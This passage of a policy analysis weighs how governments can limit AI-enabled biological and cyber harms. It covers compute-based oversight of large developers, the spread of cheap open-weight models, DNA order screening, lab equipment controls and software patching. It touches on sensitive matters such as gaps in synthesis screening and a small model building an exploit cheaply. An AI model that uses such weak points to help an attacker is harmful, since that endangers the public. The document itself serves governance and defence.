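Kembery discusses a broader form of this objection, that everyone has a right to share in scientific advances. He replies that nobody applies such a right without limits, since companies and laboratories already keep much of their work confidential. He worries more about how hard it is to decide which information is dangerous, because information that looks harmless may turn out to give a model new abilities. That is a good reason to keep any restriction narrow. A rule covering only a few kinds of measurement on the most dangerous pathogens would affect far fewer researchers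 than one covering all data on viruses, which would burden thousands.

### DNA orders, laboratory skill and software fixes

Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments also control the physical things an attacker needs, such as DNA synthesis and laboratory equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and ask why the customer wants it. This screening works the same whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook, so cheaper training does not directly let a group bypass it.

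Screening protects people only if nearly every supplier does it, because an attacker needs just one that does not. A country that requires screening is still exposed to suppliers elsewhere that don't screen. Comparing orders with known sequences is also less reliable for new designs, which biological models may make more common, so suppliers would have to keep improving their screening as those models improved. These gaps are serious, but governments can close them without knowing who has trained a model.

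Laboratory skill is another obstacle that does not depend on who trained the model. A better model might give a group some of the practical judgement that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, whether the group downloaded the model or trained it. Controls on laboratory equipment would slow a group down even if the model's advice was good. But much of that equipment has ordinary uses, so legitimate researchers would raise the same objection to strict controls as they would to controls on data.

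Software fixes also work against every attacker. A small version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit from two known flaws for $20.40, but the exploit would not have worked on a computer with both flaws fixed.

Pilz and colleagues add that the law may limit how well defenders can use AI. A defensive system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates its own risks. A system that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. They also doubt that leading companies will always build defensive tools unprompted, so governments may have to pay for them.

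### Whether overseeing large developers is enough

Kembery argued in 2024 that existing governance relied on a "Big Compute" paradigm, which assumed that powerful models would remain expensive and that few companies could build them, using large clusters that governments could find. He warned that these assumptions might not hold, and described a "proliferation paradigm" in which dangerous models may be small, hidden from regulators, improved after their release, trained on decentralised computers or available as open weights. Regulators would then see less, have many more people to supervise and be unable to reverse a release.

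Much of this has happened since. The compute needed to match an existing model has fallen quickly, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. Kembery also compared AI capabilities to a high-water mark, because older models can become dangerous again when people improve them. GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, fits that description. His concern about decentralised computing has less support so far. In 2024 he found that Akash, a marketplace for such computing, offered 85 A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400.

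Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing large developers can still address the worst risks, "at least for a time". New dangerous abilities probably require the highest performance, so the developers that spend the most are likely to encounter them first. Governments could require these developers to test for them and share what they find. Claude Mythos Preview followed this pattern. But within five months, the Chinese company Z.ai published a model that matched it on one test, and American oversight would not have prevented that release.

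A danger could first appear in a specialised biological model like Evo 2, whose training compute is well below the EU threshold, and a rule based only on compute would not flag it. Governments could instead set separate rules for models trained on particular kinds of biological data, which would cover small biological models without covering every language model of the same size.

Kembery disagrees with Pilz and colleagues less than their different emphases suggest. He expects compute to remain important for governing the largest models, and they accept that overseeing compute may not be enough if AI lets individuals cause great harm. Oversight of large developers is most useful as an early warning. A government can learn that a dangerous ability exists before small groups can obtain it, but then has perhaps a few months to get DNA suppliers to screen orders and hospitals to install fixes.
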